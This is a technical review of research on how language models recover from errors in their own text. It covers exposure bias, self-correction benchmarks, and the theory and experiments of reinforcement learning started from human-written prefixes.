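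Between an unsupported claim and the next claim, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to lower the probability of the tokens on which it and the original model disagreed most, while keeping the models' average disagreement fixed. This prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second errors. So what happens between two claims does affect the later one. But the reweighting also brings in the stronger model's knowledge, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the intervention stopped the first error from causing the second or supplied missing facts.

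### The same error in two places

If a model knows how to fix an error in its own text but doesn't, it should fix the same error more easily when someone else makes it. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* on 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Each test placed a wrong answer to a question, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The two versions differed only in the markers that show whose turn it is. The model then continued the text, and a judge model checked whether it reached the right answer.

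Tsui used three sets of errors: 286 mistakes on trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions with a mistake inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions to harder problems with real mistakes by language models. The table gives average accuracy across the 14 models.

| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's own reply | In its own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial slips | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
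| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

He defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of a model's accuracy on errors in its own reply to its accuracy on errors in the user's message. The average is 64.5 per cent, so missing knowledge is not the main problem for these errors. A tendency to stay consistent with the false statement does not explain the result well either, because adding the single word "Wait" restored most of the accuracy while the statement stayed in place.

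Tsui attributes the blind spot to training text. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in fine-tuning datasets. In the usual collections of polished answers, the median answer contained none, while in two collections written by reasoning models the medians were 30 and 170. Polished answers often correct a user but rarely make a mistake and then take it back. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. This is the best evidence that a real exposure bias, a shortage of a certain kind of prefix in training, stops models from repairing errors they are able to repair.

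He also found that the turn markers affect the network's internal activations. He averaged the difference in activations between the two placements and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply, leaving the text unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on the school maths errors from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9.

The comparison is confounded by where the wrong answer appears. A question followed by a user's wrong answer looks like a request to check it, whereas a complete answer in the model's own turn looks finished, so the likely next token is the one that ends the turn. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from models ending the turn because the answer looks complete.

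The effect is also much smaller on natural mistakes. Tsui took errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. These rates are a minimum, since a wrong answer in the user's message may itself mislead the model, but they fit the 2 in 111 that Sadi and colleagues found. A model can fix most of the errors an experimenter plants, but fewer of its own, because those are concentrated where it lacks knowledge.

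### Wrong turns in a reasoning model's working

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and their training rewards a correct final answer, so they should be the best at recovery. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* by writing the start of the models' working on questions from five benchmarks in maths, science and coding. The planted text was empty rambling, working for an unrelated question, working for a slightly altered version of the question, or working on the right question that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers left the working open so that the model could notice the problem and change course.

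The main models were DeepSeek's R1-Distill family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored above 70 per cent on average without planted text. Every kind of planted text lowered their accuracy, in the worst case by 92 per cent of its original value. But when Yang and colleagues showed the same models the same text and asked whether it addressed the right question, the larger models spotted unrelated reasoning almost perfectly. The models had been told what kind of fault to look for, which makes it easier to spot than when unprompted. All the models were poor at spotting reasoning that addressed the right question but got it wrong.

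Yang and colleagues read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model after it was given the first tenth of a solution to an unrelated problem. In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued in the style of the unrelated text. In 29 of them, it stopped to check its work but checked a detail of the wrong problem. In 16 of the 30 successes, it identified that it was answering the wrong question.

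Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong working and for full-length working on an altered question, but accuracy was still about half the normal level or lower. Telling the model in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Instructions also failed with a speech model. In *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a wrong earlier emotion label swayed the model at least 59.7 per cent of the time, even when the prompt told it to ignore the label.

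These results seem to conflict with those of Tsui, who tested two of the same R1-Distill models. The 70-billion-parameter version overcame a planted error in school maths 91.6 per cent of the time when the error was in its own reply, and 88.9 per cent of the time when it was in the user's message. The amount of planted text may explain the difference. Tsui planted a short solution containing a mistake, while Yang and colleagues planted up to a full chain of working with its own conclusion. The benchmarks also differ, and some of Yang and colleagues' questions are far harder.

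*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model it tested recovered from some artificial errors in its reasoning, including models not trained to do so. On one maths benchmark, the ordinary models Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as the reasoning model QwQ 32B. QwQ did worse when it had to continue reasoning written in a format other than its own. That drop looks like exposure bias in a skill the model acquired by training on its own text.

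None of these planted passages is a mistake that the model made itself. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) comes closer by using failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It cuts each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and has the model continue 16 times from each cut. The share of correct results estimates the value of the prefix before that cut. In the attempts that the paper charts, the value is high at the early cuts, drops sharply at some point, and stays low. One short stretch of the working therefore seems to decide the outcome, and the model rarely recovers after it. Next-token loss would probably not look unusual in that stretch.

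### Whether larger models recover better

Larger models know more, so they should make fewer mistakes and recognise more of them. Whether they recover better depends on the kind of mistake.

After a short opening from an unrelated problem, the smallest model that Yang and colleagues tested did 1.3 times as well as the largest, and the pattern also appeared in two other model families. The gap was smaller after longer openings. Larger models may do worse because they continue whatever text they receive more faithfully. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for irrelevant steps scattered through otherwise sound reasoning. Almost every model ignored them, and only a 3-billion-parameter model lost much accuracy (6 per cent). Large models may be good at ignoring irrelevant steps while solving the right problem but bad at abandoning the wrong problem.

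In Tsui's tests, larger models did not always recover better from their own mistakes. When their replies contained school maths errors, Llama's share of correct answers rose from 1.9 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 27.5 per cent at 70 billion, and Qwen2.5's rose from 19 per cent at 7 billion to 58 per cent at 72 billion. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 9 per cent at 14 billion and 7 per cent at 235 billion. A model's training seems to matter more than its size.

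In Chakrabarti's results, a larger model deteriorated faster over a long answer but was far more accurate at every stage, which is a milder finding than his claim that bigger models are less reliable. On one benchmark of long factual answers, the share of unsupported claims from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 63 per cent to about 72 per cent, a relative increase of 14 per cent. The 32-billion model's share rose from 11 per cent to about 28 per cent, a relative increase of 153 per cent. Answers also tend to move from well-known facts to obscure ones, which would hurt a model that starts with the well-known facts right more than one that starts with them wrong.

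### Training on flawed prefixes

If models fail to correct themselves because their training text contains few corrections, adding some should help. Zhang and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and Tsui tested it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces from reasoning models, over 98 per cent of them not about mathematics. The model's accuracy on school maths errors in its own reply rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent. Averaged over his three sets of errors, the blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. A small part of that reduction arose because the blind spot is measured relative to accuracy on the user's errors, which fell on two of the three sets. On school maths the blind spot fell from 97 to 35 per cent, but would have fallen only to about 44 if accuracy on the user's errors had held steady. Tsui tested only planted errors here, and given the low figures for natural ones, the gain in ordinary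 use would probably be smaller.

The method in *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains on the model's own flawed text. It keeps an answer up to a point after a mistake, pairs this prefix with a newly sampled continuation that corrects it, and fine-tunes the model on the pair. The loss counts only the tokens of the continuation:

loss = − Σ (j = 1 to m) log P(token j of the continuation | problem, flawed prefix, earlier tokens of the continuation)

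Leaving out the flawed part matters because teacher forcing on the whole text would also train the model to write the mistake. The scheme resembles DAgger but uses the model's own successful attempts instead of an expert, so it has no examples for prefixes from which the model never succeeds. If values collapse after one bad step, as they did for Qwen3-4B, this excludes many of the prefixes where the model most needs help.

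Reinforcement learning can start from flawed prefixes too. In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) start rollouts from weaker models' faulty reasoning and reward the model for finishing correctly. They report higher scores than RL from the bare prompt on competition maths and interactive tasks, and more self-correction as the training became harder. But a weaker model's mistakes are easier for a model to spot than its own, and the higher scores could come from better reasoning in general rather than better recovery from mistakes.

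The most direct test is in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), which starts RL from prefixes of the model's own failed attempts. One version uses prefixes from which the model succeeds about half the time, because it learns nothing from a prefix where it always succeeds or always fails. To measure recovery, the researchers took 131 maths questions that each of five models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. For each model and question, they cut one wrong answer at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. They report that the models trained on failed prefixes recovered better from early mistakes.

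This is close to the right experiment because the errors are the models' own. But each model was tested on its own wrong answers, and a better-trained model may make milder mistakes that are easier to correct. The 131 questions also exclude any that one of the models always failed, so the test omits cases where a model lacks the knowledge entirely. Giving all five models the same pool of wrong prefixes, with some from each model, would show whether training made them better at recovering or only made their mistakes milder.

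## When the guarantee for reset training fails

The *H* · C · ε bound for dataset resets assumes that the model can learn the best next token at all the reset prefixes at once. If it can't, training from human prefixes can lead to lower reward in deployment than training from the prompt alone, even when every human prefix is excellent.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, each either A or B. AA gets a reward of 1, BB gets 0.8, and AB and BA get nothing. People always write AA. The model opens with A only 30 per cent of the time and cannot change that. It must also use the same second token after either opening, so it can only learn whether that token should be A or B.

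| Second token | Reward after the human prefix A | Reward from the bare prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

In use, the model should write B. Now let a share β of the training rollouts start after the human-written A and the rest from the bare prompt. The average training rewards are

second token A: β × 1 + (1 − β) × 0.30

second token B: β × 0 + (1 − β) × 0.56

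The two tokens have the same average reward in training at β = 0.26/1.26, or about 0.21. With any larger share of human prefixes, training leads the model to choose A, and the reward in use falls from 0.56 to 0.30. More rollouts only make the model more likely to choose the wrong token. Mixing the two tokens does not help either, because the average reward is linear in the probability of A, so it is highest when that probability is 0 or 1.

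The bound still holds here, but it is lower for the policy that does worse in use. The human writer scores 1, and the model falls short of that by 0.70 if its second token is A and by 0.44 if it is B. The bound is the sum of the model's regret on the human's prefixes. If the second token is A, the regret is 0.70 at the bare prompt, because the model opens with A too rarely, and zero after the human's A, for a total of 0.70. If it is B, the regret is 0.24 at the bare prompt and 1 after the human's A, for a total of 1.24.

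### What the model is able to represent

A model's policy class is the set of policies it could become through training. The class is realizable if it contains an optimal policy, one that writes the best next token after every prefix, and misspecified if it does not.

Policy completeness is a stronger condition than realizability. For any policy in the class that writes the rest of the answer after a given position, the class must also contain a policy that picks the best token at that position after every prefix, given that continuation. Realizability requires this only for the optimal continuation, while completeness also requires it for the poor continuations that a model produces early in training.

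The two-token model fails both conditions because the best second token is A after A and B after B, and no policy in its class follows this rule. If its second token could depend on the first, the model could earn 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 without changing its openings.

A large network can easily tell an A from a B, so real models would fail in less obvious ways. A small model may lack the capacity to continue both an expert's elegant opening and its own clumsy one well. The KL penalty that keeps a model close to its fine-tuned version also limits how much its openings can change.

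Krishnamurthy and colleagues show how a lack of completeness enters the bound. The completeness error at a step is the average reward lost on the reset prefixes because one policy from the class has to serve them all. Then

gap ≤ *H* · C · ε + C × (sum of the completeness errors over the *H* steps)

With *H* = 50 and C = 4, an error of 0.0005 at every step adds 0.1 to the gap. An error of 0.005 adds 1, which is the whole range of the reward. More rollouts reduce ε but not the completeness errors.

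### Three strengths of coverage

A better reset distribution μ might compensate for an incomplete class. The coefficient C above compares μ with a single comparator. Theorists also study three stronger notions.

- Policy-class coverage takes the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state and how often μ supplies that state, over every policy in the class.
- All-policy coverage takes the same ratio over every possible policy, including those the model cannot represent.
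- Pushforward coverage looks at single steps. It takes the chance that some action in some state leads to a given next state, divided by the weight that μ gives to that next state, and finds the largest such ratio.

Each coefficient is at least as large as the one before it, so a small pushforward coefficient is the strongest condition on the resets. It covers every state reachable in one step, including from states the learner would never reach by itself.

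### Good coverage without completeness

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, separates two difficulties for a learner. The first is exploration, which means finding the good states. The second, which Li calls error amplification, is that the learner must allow for its own later mistakes when it makes a choice now. Resets from a good distribution deal with exploration, while completeness controls error amplification in the classical proofs.

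Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can do without completeness, even if the resets are good. Their proof uses a combination lock, a task in which only one secret sequence of *H* actions works and the learner gets no sign of progress along the way.

The lock has good, bad and decoy states. From the real start, the secret sequence keeps the learner in good states and earns a reward of 1. A wrong action before the last step moves the learner to a bad state for the rest of the run, where it earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Decoy states work like good states, except that the final reward is reversed and the learner cannot reach them from the real start. The learner sees each state as one of an enormous number of observations, so it almost never sees the same observation twice and cannot learn to tell the three kinds of state apart.

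A reset puts the learner in a good state a quarter of the time, in a bad state half the time and in a decoy a quarter of the time. The correct remaining sequence succeeds from every good state, from half the bad ones and from no decoy, so it succeeds half the time overall. If the learner changes only the last action, it fails from the good states and succeeds from the decoys, so it again succeeds half the time. Every other sequence ends in a bad state and also succeeds half the time. Rollouts from resets therefore contain no information about the secret sequence, and the learner has to guess it from the real start. With two actions and 50 steps, there are about 10^15 sequences. The policy-class coefficient in this theorem is only 6.

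The class in that construction is misspecified. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also showed that the classical algorithms can still fail when the class is realizable but not complete. Their counterexample for policy search by dynamic programming, which learns the last token first and works backwards, has only two steps. In terms of prompts and tokens, users send only prompt P, but three quarters of the resets for the first step use another prompt, Q. The model has to use the same first token for both prompts and the same second token everywhere.

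| Prompt and first token | Reward if the second token is 0 | Reward if the second token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, then 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Q, then 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Q, then 1 | 0 | 1 |

Writing 1 both times is the best policy after every prefix, so the class is realizable. The algorithm learns the second token first, from resets that start equally often from P0 and P1, the two prefixes users can lead to. Averaged over these prefixes, 0 scores 0.495 as the second token and 1 scores 0.5. This difference is so small that, with a limited number of rollouts, the algorithm picks 0 nearly half the time.

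It then keeps that choice and learns the first token. Opening with 0 earns nothing from P and 0.99 from Q, an average of 0.74. Opening with 1 earns 0.99 from P and nothing from Q, an average of 0.25. The algorithm therefore opens with 0 and earns nothing from the only prompt that users send, although it could have earned 1. The resets cover everything users' prompts can lead to, with a coverage coefficient of 4. As the 0.99 reward approaches 1, the algorithm needs more and more rollouts to avoid this mistake, so no fixed number is always enough.

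The failure occurs because Q takes up training weight but never appears in use. A human-written prefix that the model would never write itself could cause the same failure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this kind of coverage "somewhat unnatural", and they also analyse resets that some mixture of policies in the class could have produced. With such resets the algorithm succeeds given enough rollouts, but in the worst case the number needed grows like the coverage coefficient raised to a power proportional to *H*. With a coefficient of 4 and 50 steps, 4^50 is about 10^30. In DR-PO's theorem the prefixes come from the fine-tuned model, so the resets meet the mixture condition if that model is in the class. Human-written prefixes generally don't. Conservative policy iteration also fails on Krishnamurthy and colleagues' constructions.

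### Realizable classes and longer answers

Krishnamurthy and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could learn efficiently from good resets when the class is realizable. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) shows that the answer depends on the kind of coverage. The table gives the number of rollouts needed when the coverage coefficient is a small constant.

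| Policy class | Policy-class or all-policy coverage | Pushforward coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Polynomial in *H* | Polynomial in *H* |
| Realizable, not complete | Exponential in *H* | Exponential in √*H* |
| Misspecified | Exponential in *H* | Exponential in *H* |

The proof for all-policy coverage uses a more elaborate lock with good, bad, verifier and neutral states. From the real start, the learner earns a reward of 0.5 if its first *H*/2 actions are all correct and nothing otherwise. Resets in the first half place the learner in each of the four kinds of state equally often. From a verifier state, the learner can earn a reward of 1 only if every remaining action is correct, including second-half actions, which don't affect the reward from the real start. A mistake in the second half sends it to a bad state.

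As a result, after a first-half reset, any sequence containing a mistake earns 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise, wherever the mistake falls. The learner cannot work backwards from the middle, because it would first have to know the second-half actions. Second-half resets don't reveal those actions, because they supply only good and bad states, where every sequence does equally well. The learner therefore still has to guess, even though the all-policy coefficient is at most 4.

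Pushforward coverage rules this trick out. One step from a first-half verifier state can lead to a second-half verifier state, so the resets would have to include those states too, and the learner could then find the last actions first. Li uses this in an algorithm that works backwards in blocks of √*H* steps. It tries action sequences at random within each block, and an error can multiply by the pushforward coefficient between blocks. With 100 steps, two actions and a coefficient of 8, the error multiplies at 9 block boundaries, compared with 99 steps for the one-step-at-a-time method. But the proof still requires roughly 2^10 × 8^18 rollouts per block before other factors, or about 2 × 10^19. A second lock example shows that no algorithm can improve on the √*H* in the exponent.

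Li's paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and Li states that the results came from GPT 5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model. The proof of the upper bound is short and complete. The proofs of the lower bounds are only sketched and omit the formal information-theoretic steps, but the reward calculations behind them are simple enough to check by hand and are correct.

### What this means for text

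In text, a prefix contains its whole history, so the stronger kinds of coverage are impossible in practice. Let V be the vocabulary size. There are V^*h* different prefixes of *h* answer tokens, and the weights μ gives them add up to 1, so at least one has a weight of at most 1/V^*h*. Some policy writes that prefix every time, so the all-policy coefficient is at least V^*h*. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it is at least 2.5 billion after two tokens and about 10^47 after ten.

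Pushforward coverage is equally hard to achieve in text. Appending a token always leads to one particular prefix, so the pushforward coefficient is also 1 divided by the smallest weight. Both coefficients remain large even if the vocabulary is limited to sensible words, since two acceptable choices at each of 50 positions already give a coefficient of at least 10^15. Policy-class coverage has the same problem if the class is flexible. If a model could learn to write any one of a million different answers nearly every time, the coefficient must be about a million.

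This leaves coverage of one comparator, the only condition that the *H* · C · ε bound places on the resets. For text, better resets could not replace completeness in these theorems unless they included every possible prefix.

The impossibility results do not apply to text either. They assume all-policy or pushforward coefficients of 4 or 8, which text cannot have. They also assume that the learner never sees the same state twice, but a developer can restart a language model from the same prefix a thousand times and try a different token each time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this ability would let the learner solve their lock by identifying the last states from their rewards and then working backwards.

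They turned the idea into an algorithm for learners that have good resets and can also return to any state they have seen. The algorithm samples a manageable number of states, estimates how each action moves between them, and uses this small model of the task to predict the value of every policy in the class. It requires neither completeness nor realizability. But its complexity grows with the pushforward coefficient and with the number of hidden states behind the observations, and both may be extremely large for text.

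Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove that a learner with a complete class can need exponentially many samples without a good reset distribution, even if it can query any state it chooses. Similarly, a developer who can start a model from any prefix still has to know which prefixes are worth trying, and a collection of human answers provides that information.

### Prefixes from a teacher

Researchers in language processing encountered the problem of unrepresentative prefixes some years before large language models. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Kai-Wei Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied programs that build an output step by step, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. (Jonathan Chang, first author of the DR-PO paper, is a different person.) To train at a given point in the sequence, a roll-in policy produces everything before that point and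 a roll-out policy produces everything after it. Either can be the learner or a reference policy, which usually comes from the correct answers. In these terms, a dataset reset is a reference roll-in with a learned roll-out.

Chang and colleagues prove that reference roll-ins are "inconsistent", meaning that the learner's training regret can vanish while its result in use stays worse than the reference's by a fixed amount. In the case closest to reset training, the learner cannot tell two first actions apart and chooses between them at random, while the reference always takes the better one. The learner therefore never gets a training example for the decision on the other branch. It can choose the worst action there without affecting its training regret, yet it reaches that branch half the time in use.

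Their regret compares the learner with the best policy in its class, while the *H* · C · ε bound compares it with the best token, so the two results agree. At the first decision, the learner is as good as its class allows but still loses a great deal against the best token, so the bound's ε never becomes small.

The counterexample matters less for reset training as developers practise it. Chang and colleagues train the learner only on the decision immediately after the roll-in, whereas methods based on PPO update every token the model writes after the reset. So with PPO, a rollout from the bare prompt trains the model on its own second-best branch. The problem returns in full if no rollouts start from the bare prompt, or if so few do that human prefixes dominate the updates.

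Their parsing experiment gives direct evidence on who should write the prefix. The scores are the percentage of words the parser attached to the correct parent word. In every case here, the learner produced everything after the training point.

| Quality of the reference | Reference produces the earlier steps | Learner produces the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 81.6 | 86.8 |
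| Arbitrary legal actions | 66.7 | 87.5 |

The right-hand column never uses the reference, so its three values should be the same, and their spread of 0.7 points gives a rough idea of the noise. Starting after an optimal reference was better by 1.3 points, about twice that spread, while starting after a bad one was worse by about 21 points. The quality of the prefixes therefore mattered far more than whether the model had produced them itself. Chang and colleagues conclude that rolling in with the reference is always bad, but this comparison does not support that conclusion when the reference is optimal. In part-of-speech tagging, the two choices tied at 94.1 per cent.

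They recommend having the learner produce the earlier steps and a mixture of learner and reference produce the later ones. This scored 90.5, 90.2 and 89.4 in the three rows, better than every entry in the table. The method is the reverse of a dataset reset, and it suits parsing because a program can work out a good continuation from any partial parse. For text it would need what DAgger needs, a writer who can continue the model's drafts.

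### Experts that the learner cannot copy

Robotics researchers have tested resets on a similar problem, in which the learner sees an expert's behaviour but no reward. Inverse reinforcement learning handles this by alternating between looking for a reward function that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's and improving the learner under that reward. The second step is a full RL problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2023) shows that the number of trials this step takes can grow exponentially with *H*, but grows only polynomially if the learner starts from states in the expert's demonstrations.

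But the learner's shortfall can grow with the square of *H*. Swamy and colleagues use a scale on which the total reward can reach *H*, so this is the *H* · C · ε bound with C = 1 in different units. They also construct a task where the shortfall is that large, so a better proof could not remove this growth for resets of this kind. Ordinary inverse RL from the true start avoids the growth but may have to explore for an exponentially long time.

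They therefore combine the two by starting a share β of the rollouts from expert states and the rest in the ordinary way. They can prove only that the better of the two guarantees applies, and both guarantees depend on errors measured separately on each kind of start. They explain that good performance on a mixture of starts is little evidence of good performance on either kind alone. The two-token example shows this. At β = 0.5, choosing A earns 0.65 on the mixture and choosing B earns only 0.28, but B is better from the bare prompt.

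In Swamy and colleagues' simulated walking tasks, β = 0.5 worked better than β = 1. They suspect that the ordinary starts taught the learner to get from standing still to the expert's stride. In a large maze, where finding the goal is the main difficulty, β = 1 worked best. They recommend a higher β when exploration is harder. But their theory assumes that the expert's policy is in the learner's policy class, so that the learner could in principle reach the expert's states.

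In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the learner can copy the expert. They describe two ways expert states can then mislead it. A robot may be able to complete a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there itself. Or it may bring a peg close to a hole, as the person did, but lack the sense of touch to insert it. Similarly, a language model may finish a proof well after a lemma it would never have thought of, or it may start on an expert's line of argument that it cannot complete.

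Their guarantee for expert resets limits the shortfall to

*H* × (completeness error) + *H*² × (optimisation error) + *H* × (a term that shrinks as training continues)

The completeness error is the worst case over all the rewards the learner might have to consider, measured on the expert's states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the first term grows only in proportion to *H*, but this holds only if the completeness error stays constant as tasks get longer, and the error can be as large as *H*. Total reward is at most *H*, so the error must also be below 1 for the bound to be informative.

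An earlier lower bound shows why some such assumption is necessary. A learner whose policy class lacks the expert's policy may need exponentially many queries, even if it can ask the expert to rate any action in any state. The demonstrations contain enough information, so the obstacle is computation and interaction. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give another method that needs only a modest number of demonstrations, but it compares every pair of policies in the class, which is impossible for neural networks.

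The recommended resets are states that the best policy within the learner's own class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so the suggested workaround is to add data from a weaker source that the learner can imitate, such as poorer demonstrations by a robot of the same build. If a share *s* of the resets comes from a source that covers the best attainable policy with coefficient C, the mixture covers it with a coefficient of at most C/*s*.

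One experiment compared expert resets with resets to states from the best attainable policy, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In one version, a barrier blocked the expert's route. In another, a time limit kept the learner from reaching the second half. The robot learned faster with resets to the best attainable policy's states than with expert resets. In the more severe of the two cases, resetting to those states was the only interactive method that solved the maze. A further test changed the robot's limb lengths, which made the expert's states physically impossible, and resets to the best attainable policy's states beat ordinary starts.

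These experiments are a best case, because the resets in the main comparisons came from the policy the learner was trying to find. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis ignores whether a policy can recover from its mistakes. The completeness error may be no different on a task where one slip is final, such as walking along a cliff edge, than on a task that allows recovery.

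### Matching the learner's prefixes or leading them

The two-token example shows that the advice about attainable policies needs a further condition. The best policy in the class opens with A 30 per cent of the time and then always writes B. Suppose half of the resets for the second token come from that policy's openings and half from the human's opening, A. The mixture covers the policy with a coefficient of 2, but writing A second earns 0.65 on these resets and writing B earns 0.28, so training still wrongly picks A.

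The older guarantee by Bagnell and colleagues, which uses the distance between distributions instead of their ratio, is more reliable here. It compares the learner with a policy in its own class and doesn't need completeness, because each training step picks the best choice in the class for the reset prefixes. If those prefixes occur about as often as in the attainable policy's own writing, that choice is also nearly the best in use. When a share *m* of the resets is human, the distance at the second token is 1.4*m*. Training goes wrong when *m* is about 0.21. The distance there is 0.29 and the actual loss is 0.26, so the guarantee is nearly exact in this case.

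Keeping the reset prefixes close to what the model writes by itself, as this suggests, would lose the main benefit of human prefixes. Suppose the model can now change its opening as well as its second token. It still starts at 30 per cent A, begins with an even choice of second token, and improves by small steps. If it trains from the bare prompt, it learns to write B second, because B is better for its current openings. B then becomes the better opening too, and the model ends at BB with a reward of 0.8. If it trains from human prefixes, it learns to write A second, which makes A the better opening, and it ends at AA with a reward of 1. The table shows the final reward in use for four ways of choosing where rollouts start.

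| Start of the training rollouts | Model cannot change its opening | Model can change its opening |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt, or openings by the current model | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Half human prefixes, half bare prompt | 0.30 | 1 |
| Half openings by the best attainable policy, half bare prompt | 0.56 | 1 |
| Human prefixes at first, fading to the bare prompt alone | 0.56 | 1 |

Using openings from the best attainable policy works in both columns, but a developer would need to have that policy already. Fading out the human prefixes also works in both columns and doesn't require that policy. However, when the model cannot change its opening, fading works only if the model can still switch its second token late in training, and switching becomes slow once the model gives A a probability close to 1. Swamy and colleagues proposed such a schedule, with β falling from 1 to 0 during training. In their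 walking tasks, a more complex schedule of this kind did no better than a constant β of 0.5, though they expected it might do better on other problems.

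## Does training from human prefixes carry over in practice?

Under the theory of dataset resets, RL from human prefixes could either raise a model's reward from the bare prompt or teach skills that work only after a human-written opening. Since 2024, several groups have trained models this way and tested them with no prefix. These models nearly always beat models trained only from the bare prompt. It is less clear how much of the gain depends on the prefixes being human-written.

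### Short summaries

In 2024 Chang and colleagues ran one of the first direct tests, using Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. They fine-tuned it on Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then trained it further with RL. In DR-PO, their method with dataset resets, each rollout continued a human summary from a random point, while in ordinary PPO each rollout started from the post alone. At test time both models wrote summaries of at most 53 tokens from the post alone. GPT-4 compared these with human summaries for 600 posts, and the win rate is the share of posts for which it preferred the model's summary.

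| Training | Win rate | Reward-model score | Word overlap with the human summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.6% | −0.51 | 32.2 |
| DPO (fits human preferences without rollouts) | 52.6% | – | 30.0 |
| PPO from the bare prompt | 62.3% | 1.17 | 33.7 |
| DR-PO from human prefixes | 70.2% | 1.52 | 33.7 |

DR-PO's win rate was about eight points higher than PPO's, and win rates varied by about two points across three training runs. Word overlap with the human summaries was the same for both, so training from human openings did not make the model's wording more human.

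Chang and colleagues also varied the reset proportion β, with one training run for each value.

| β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 60.7% | 61.7% | 66.5% | 64.3% | 68.5% |

With 600 posts, the choice of posts alone makes each figure uncertain by about two points, so the dip at 0.75 could easily be chance. The overall rise is probably real, since it matches the main result.

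The model trained at β = 1 wrote the best summaries from the bare prompt. This is surprising, because none of its training rollouts started there and the theory's guarantee no longer holds. With a 40-token human summary, the model never practises choosing the first token and chooses the second in only about one rollout in 39. But supervised fine-tuning had already taught it how summaries open, and a good summary can usually start with any sensible word. The missing practice might matter more for a maths solution that depends on its first step.

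DR-PO's lead carried over to other material. When the models summarised news articles without further training, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summary to the human one 12.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for PPO and 6.0 per cent for DPO. These differences are small, and all three models lost to the human summaries about nine times in ten. Chang and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to give helpful answers in dialogue, and report that DR-PO beat PPO and DPO at every size.

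Using GPT-4 as the judge weakens this evidence. In one example from Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summary because it was "more detailed" and found the human one too abbreviated. Another DR-PO summary in the paper repeats the post's title almost word for word. A win rate of 70 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model summarises better than people do. The comparison could also favour whichever method optimises most strongly for the kind of summary that both GPT-4 and the reward model score highly.

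The experiment also doesn't show that the improvement came from the human text. Starting partway through a text makes RL easier no matter who wrote the opening. If a rollout begins after token 30 of a 50-token summary, the model chose only the last 20 tokens, so the reward gives it a clearer signal about which of its choices to change. Chang and colleagues mention an earlier method, PPO++, in which the fine-tuned model writes the opening and the model in training continues it. PPO++ also beat plain PPO on some benchmarks. Chang and colleagues did not compare training from human openings with training from the model's own openings while keeping everything else equal, and they did not compare the quality of the text a model writes after each kind of prefix.

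### Solutions to maths problems

A program can check the answers to maths problems, so they don't need a judge. They also suit resets, since a model may almost never finish a long solution correctly from the prompt alone.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied resets to Llama 2 7B in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R3, cuts each correct solution at five or six points and mixes rollouts from all of them, including the bare prompt. R3 and the ordinary RL baseline both started from a supervised fine-tuned model, and R3 scored higher on all eight reasoning tasks. Xi and colleagues report the best epoch of each training run, so every score is somewhat inflated.

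They then removed the rollouts from one region of the solutions at a time. Accuracy fell most when they removed the rollouts that started farthest from the answer, and barely fell when they removed those that started closest to it. The model therefore benefits most in use from practice at writing long stretches itself.

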